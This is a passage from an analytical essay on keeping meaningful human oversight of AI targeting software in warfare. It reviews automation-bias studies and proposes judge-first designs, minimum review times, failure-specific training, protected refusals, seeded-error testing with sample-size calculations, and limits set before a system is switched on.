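Explanations from the targeting system itself may do little to improve operators' decisions. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 experiments, five of them in defence, and concluded that explanations often make a system more acceptable to people without making their decisions more accurate. In one experiment, 92 radiologists saw heatmaps of the areas that had influenced the AI. The heatmaps improved accuracy only when the AI was right, and tended to encourage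 over-diagnosis when it was wrong.

The review also includes a maze-solving experiment with 731 people in which explanations did reduce over-reliance under some conditions. Results may differ because some explanations make the answer easier to check than others do. A display that marks the supposed launch tubes in the raw image would probably help an officer more than a paragraph of reasons. Romeo and Conti covered only English-language journal articles and acknowledge that their search missed several relevant studies, so their conclusion is a reasonable guide to design but not a precise estimate.

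### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Where time allows, the officer should look at the image, record a judgment, and only then see what the software recommends. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two similar designs with 199 people recruited online. Participants picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from pictures of meals, with help from a simulated AI that was right 75 per cent of the time. Some saw its suggestion at once. Others had to answer first, click to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

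When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion followed it 64 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent across the three other designs. They picked the right ingredient 8 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for the other designs. People with no AI got 49 per cent of the same items right, so the three designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost when people saw the wrong suggestion immediately.

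The slower designs may also have made people do worse when the AI was right. Across all items, the two groups scored almost the same (56 and 57 per cent). Since a quarter of the items had wrong suggestions, these averages imply that people using the slower designs scored about five points lower on the rest. This estimate is rough and the difference could be due to chance, but it is a reason to measure how often people reject correct suggestions as well as how often they miss wrong ones.

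*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examined a stricter separation, in which a person and an AI judge each case independently and a second person decides the cases on which they disagree. The researchers simulated this by recombining more than 41,000 human decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. On average, this arrangement was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, but it was about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77 per cent of the time.

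A commander who chose this method for its overall accuracy could therefore make more wrong attacks. Suppose each person is right 80 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent. If two people must agree to refuse a nomination, they will stop 64 per cent of the wrong ones and 4 per cent of the correct ones. If the first person's disagreement is enough to hold the strike, the figures are 80 and 20 per cent. The second rule suits a target that will still be there tomorrow. The first needs more staff, since Berger and colleagues needed a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases.

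Another option is a system that gives no recommendation but offers evidence for and against whatever the person is considering, as *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, compared this approach with ordinary recommendations in an experiment where 290 people judged whether sets of words shared a theme. People who got recommendations accepted a theme on less evidence, although their overall accuracy was no different. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation needed about as much evidence as people with no AI, but took about 49 seconds per decision instead of 29. Knowing more about the task did not stop people from lowering their standard of evidence. The participants were members of the public solving word puzzles, so an analyst might behave differently.

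In targeting, unlike in these experiments, officers already know the machine's answer if they see only images the software nominated. To hide that answer, the unit would have to mix in images of places the software did not nominate, which takes up reviewing time. Officers may also resent having to judge each image before seeing the software's answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the designs that best reduce over-reliance are often the ones people find most frustrating. A frustrated officer could enter "can't tell" every time and wait for the software's answer.

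### Setting a minimum time and a maximum number

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed in April 2026 that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and it would not apply to defences that must react immediately. The group cites research, including a study of drivers in automated cars, and argues that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation and gain little after about seven.

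Understanding a traffic scene is much easier than finding out whether a building is still a barracks. The 20-second reviews reported in Gaza would satisfy a five-second rule. The group calls the rule a precondition for oversight rather than a guarantee of it. A unit should set its own minimum by timing how long good reviewers take to consult the independent source. For a building, that might be ten minutes.

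A minimum time has little effect if the officer spends it doing something else. In the meal experiment, making people wait 30 seconds was no better than letting them click for the suggestion. The timing may matter too. Romeo and Conti describe a study of 40 people in which longer observation before the AI's answer encouraged them to trust their own judgment, while less time to decide afterwards made them lean towards the AI's answer. The effect varied with the task, but it suggests that most of the minimum time should come before the officer sees the recommendation.

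The minimum review time also limits how many nominations a unit can handle. If each nomination takes at least ten minutes, three reviewers who each spend six hours a day on them can review at most 108 a day. If the software produces 400 in a day, the commander can add reviewers, raise the software's threshold or hold the rest, but asking the same three people to work faster would break the rule.

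### Training on failures and keeping skills in practice

Training should cover the specific ways the system fails. A general warning to be suspicious may only make officers refuse more nominations of every kind. An officer who knows that the software confuses irrigation pipes with rocket tubes in low sun can check those nominations more closely and treat the others normally.

Limited evidence suggests that specific knowledge helps people oversee AI. In the studies that Romeo and Conti reviewed, students assessing loans relied less on wrong predictions when they were given knowledge about lending. Nurses and doctors with training in wound care were less likely to agree with false recommendations about wounds, though people who seek out such training may differ in other ways. In a recruitment task, people who learned about possible errors checked the AI more thoroughly, but stressing their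 responsibility had no significant effect.

It is less clear whether training can reduce over-trust without increasing wrongful refusals. In another of the reviewed studies, people who saw a system's weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do, while people who saw its strengths first relied on it too much. A course that opens with a long list of failures could therefore lead officers to refuse valid targets. It seems sensible to show successes and failures in roughly the proportions officers will encounter, although rare failures will need extra examples.

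In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people followed the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong once the display included either the AI's confidence or questions about the decision. But in the meal experiment, a note showing the AI's confidence did no better than an explanation alone. Confidence scores can also mislead in unfamiliar places, where a model may assign high confidence to wrong answers.

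Officers need retraining when the software changes. Kahn and colleagues describe a 2023 recall in which Tesla sent two million cars a software update to keep drivers more engaged. Drivers needed no training or certification and could ignore the written summary. Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for users. For a targeting cell, this should mean that an officer who qualified on one version has to show that they understand the next version's weaknesses before approving its nominations.

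Officers should also spend some shifts identifying targets from raw imagery with the system off, and someone should score their results. The studies of endoscopists and pilots give reason to worry that skills fade, but they don't show how much practice prevents it. In 2013 the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed, which is a sensible precedent but doesn't establish the amount needed. A unit could begin with one unaided shift in ten and increase the share if scores fall.

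### Protecting refusals and keeping records

Refusing a nomination should take no more effort than approving one. A colonel who disagrees with a refusal should be able to order the strike only by signing for it and recording why. The colonel should not be able to pass the nomination to a more compliant officer. Appraisals should leave out the number of targets an officer approves.

There is little direct evidence that such rules help reviewers catch more errors. Aviation offers a partial precedent. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system through which American pilots can report their own mistakes in return for some protection from penalties, and it has received well over a million reports. This shows that people will report mistakes when it is safe to do so, but reporting a mistake afterwards is easier than stopping a strike. Protection could also make officers too ready to refuse,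 so the unit should investigate what was there at a sample of the targets they refused.

The record of each decision should include what the screen showed, the software version and threshold, the age of each source, the officer's first judgment, the time spent and the reason given. Investigators can't rely on memory, since pilots in the simulator experiment remembered warning signs that never appeared. But records don't improve the decision at hand, and officers who know that software is timing them may simply leave an image open for longer.

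### Testing with seeded errors

Once these measures are in place, an assessor can run an exercise to measure how many errors reviewers still approve. The assessor takes a set of nominations known to be correct and seeds it with errors, without telling the reviewers how many there are or where. Airports do something similar when software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and records whether the screener spots them. A targeting unit should use replayed data on a system with no link to any weapon, because a reviewer who approved a seeded error on a live system could start a real attack.

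The seeded errors should match the list of errors the reviewer is there to catch. To test for omission errors, the assessor can present a genuine launcher but remove the flag on the clinic next door. The scoring can use the definition of appropriate reliance in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), which requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. An officer who doubts a wrong nomination but approves it anyway should therefore be scored as having missed the error.

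The number of errors a test needs depends on the miss rate the unit wants to rule out. A reviewer who misses 5 per cent of errors has about a 4.85 per cent chance (0.95^59) of catching 59 independent errors in a row. If a reviewer catches all 59, the unit can therefore conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below 5 per cent under the conditions of the test.

| Miss rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Seeded errors needed if the reviewer misses none |
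|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

Good reviewers will often fail this test. Someone who misses only 2 per cent of errors on average has a 30 per cent chance of catching all 59. A longer test can allow one miss, since catching at least 92 out of 93 errors supports the same conclusion. The attentive reviewer in the earlier calculations, who catches 80 per cent, would almost never pass either version. The unit should therefore decide before the exercise what miss rate it can accept, and rely on a better machine or tighter limits if its reviewers can't achieve that rate.

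The errors must also be independent. If all 59 come from the same out-of-date map, a reviewer who notices that the map is old will catch every one, and the unit will have tested little more than a single error. Pooling the results of several reviewers can also hide how often an individual misses errors. Ten officers who each catch six out of six have a perfect joint score, but each officer's result is compatible with a miss rate of nearly 40 per cent.

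Exercises tend to contain too many machine errors to be realistic. If the machine is wrong once in 100 nominations, a realistic test with 59 errors needs 5,900 nominations, which would take one reviewer about 30 eight-hour shifts at 144 seconds each. A quick exercise in which one nomination in ten is wrong is still worth running, but its result is probably too favourable because people catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. Seeding a few errors into routine training over several months would give a better estimate.

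### What else the exercise should measure

The same exercise can measure the false rejection rate. This matters because a unit that reported only missed errors could pass by refusing nearly everything. The 590 nominations include 59 errors, so 531 are correct. If the reviewer refuses 27 of the correct ones, the false rejection rate is about 5 per cent, with a margin of roughly two points either way.

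Part of the test should take place at the end of a long shift, and part when nominations arrive as fast as they would on the first night of a war. Each condition needs enough errors to estimate its miss rate separately. If reviewers catch all of fifteen errors at the end of a shift, that result rules out only a miss rate above about 18 per cent.

The assessor can test for errors that the reviewer shares with the machine by putting the same false entry in the targeting database and in the reviewer's own files. The correct information might then be available only from a recent satellite image or a phone call. If every reviewer approves the target, the unit needs to change its sources, because reading the same files more carefully would not have revealed the error.

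The unit should then compare these results with those of the machine alone and of people alone. It can score the machine alone by treating every nomination as approved. To test people alone, a separate, matched group of officers should work from the raw data without the software, so that nobody sees the same case twice. For each arrangement, the unit should count wrong attacks, real targets refused or never found, and targets processed in a day.

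If the reviewers and the machine together make as many wrong attacks as the machine alone, the approval step does not improve safety. If they make more than unaided officers do, the software may be making the reviewers less watchful, as happened with the students in the flight simulator, or it may be giving them too many targets. Dividing wrong attacks by the number of targets would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

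### Why a pass may not last

A unit that fails a calm exercise will probably fail in combat too, but a pass is weaker evidence that it will succeed. Officers in an exercise know it is a test, and they have no enemy shooting at them or general waiting for the target list. The assessor can seed only errors that somebody has thought of, while an enemy looks for others. One defence is to have a separate team invent decoys and false records, and pay or promote its members for fooling the reviewers.

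The system can also perform differently in a new place. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, Maven's image recognition initially relied on data from the Middle East and Afghanistan, and was of little use for monitoring refugee movements in Ukraine until it was trained on images of that terrain. A new theatre, software version or confidence threshold should therefore prompt a new test.

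Other reasons to retest will appear in the records. Each of these warning signs may have an innocent explanation, so it should be investigated before anyone draws a conclusion.

| Sign in service | Worrying explanation | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate near 100% | Officers have stopped judging | The machine is very accurate, or someone filters out poor nominations first |
| Falling review times | Officers are skipping checks | They are more practised, or the cases are easier |
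| Only one officer ever refuses | The others don't feel free to | That officer handles the hardest cases |
| Officers rarely open the second source | They rely on the recommendation | The source is out of service or has no coverage |

The unit has to estimate the machine's error rate independently before it can interpret the officers' approval rate. If later checks suggest that 10 per cent of nominations are wrong, and officers refuse only 2 per cent, they are catching at most a fifth of the errors, even if every refusal is correct. If only 1 per cent of nominations are wrong, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent.

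### Setting limits before use

An armed force could instead put most of its effort into limits that people set before anyone switches the system on. These can restrict where and for how long the system works, what types of object it may attack and what confidence level it must reach. Santoro argues for this approach in his Modern War Institute article on the grounds that operators under pressure will not consistently balance missed threats against civilian harm.

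Limits also have practical advantages. Staff can draft them over days, with lawyers and engineers present, and test them against thousands of recorded scenes. Fatigue and the habit of approving don't weaken a limit. If a unit forbids attacks within 500 metres of any school on a current map, that rule applies as strictly to the last nomination of the night as to the first.

The main objection to such limits is that nobody can foresee every situation. Families may move into an abandoned barracks, or a ceasefire may begin at noon while the system's authority runs until six. Limits also depend on accurate information. A rule allowing attacks only on Revolutionary Guard sites would have permitted the strike in Minab, because the records still listed the school as a Guard site. Raising the confidence threshold helps only if the software's confidence scores reflect its accuracy in the place where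 it is used.

Santoro replies that a situation too new for the system is probably too new for the operator as well. This doesn't apply when the operator has information the system lacks, for example from a phone call about the ceasefire. Someone should therefore have the power to suspend the system, and the system's authorization should expire within hours rather than weeks, so that people have to reassess the situation.

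Santoro would keep operators to monitor the whole system for signs that it is going wrong, such as a drift in the pattern of its attacks. That is a better use of people than having them second-guess each target in two seconds. But they would still have to watch for a rare event, which the driver in Tempe failed to do. Software can do some of this monitoring, for example by pausing the system if it attacks twice as many objects in an hour as its planners expected. The unit can test the monitors with seeded failures of the whole system, as it tests reviewers with seeded nominations.

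Limits and review can also work together. If limits remove 60 of a machine's 100 errors and a reviewer catches 80 per cent of the rest, 8 get through. But the reviewer may catch less than 80 per cent if the limits remove the obvious errors and leave the ones that are hard to spot.

### Missile defence and a planned strike

A missile that appears 25 kilometres from a ship and flies at 900 metres a second arrives in less than 28 seconds. The crew needs much of that time to track and intercept it, and a five-second pause would let it come 4.5 kilometres closer. Control therefore has to come mainly from limits on the system's automatic mode, such as a minimum target speed, a direction of approach and a zone free of civilian air traffic. People decide when to turn the automatic mode on, and turn it off if an airliner strays into the zone. Where airliners and friendly aircraft are common, as they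 were for the crews of the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries, the limits have to be much narrower, or the commander has to accept a greater risk from missiles.

The crew must also know exactly what each command does. Americans for Responsible Innovation recounts that after the first Patriot shooting in 2003, the Army kept launchers on standby so that firing would require a deliberate human step. Before the second shooting, an officer ordered launchers to ready status, apparently meaning only to prepare them, and the system fired automatically. An exercise that included that order could have exposed the problem.

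A planned strike on a building is different because the building will usually still be there in an hour. War on the Rocks gives the example of a compound where intelligence has found an enemy commander. The strike would be lawful, but the compound is close to a site of great cultural importance, and the commander is in secret talks that might lead to a ceasefire. Under British targeting doctrine, the legal adviser considers whether a force could strike, and the policy adviser considers whether it should. Limits set in advance can help with the legal question, but the people setting them can hardly anticipate the secret talks.

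For a target like this, a person should decide after independently reviewing recent evidence, with limits as a second safeguard. This is hardest when the commander in the compound prepares to leave and the available time shrinks from hours to minutes. The unit should decide beforehand which checks it will never skip, and let the target go if there isn't time to finish them.

Many strikes fall between these cases, such as one on a launcher that may move in ten minutes. Human approval is worth waiting for in such strikes if tests show that reviewers still catch most seeded errors in the time available. If they don't, the unit needs to limit the machine's use narrowly enough to make it acceptable without reviewers. If the unit can't find such limits, it should not use the machine for that task.
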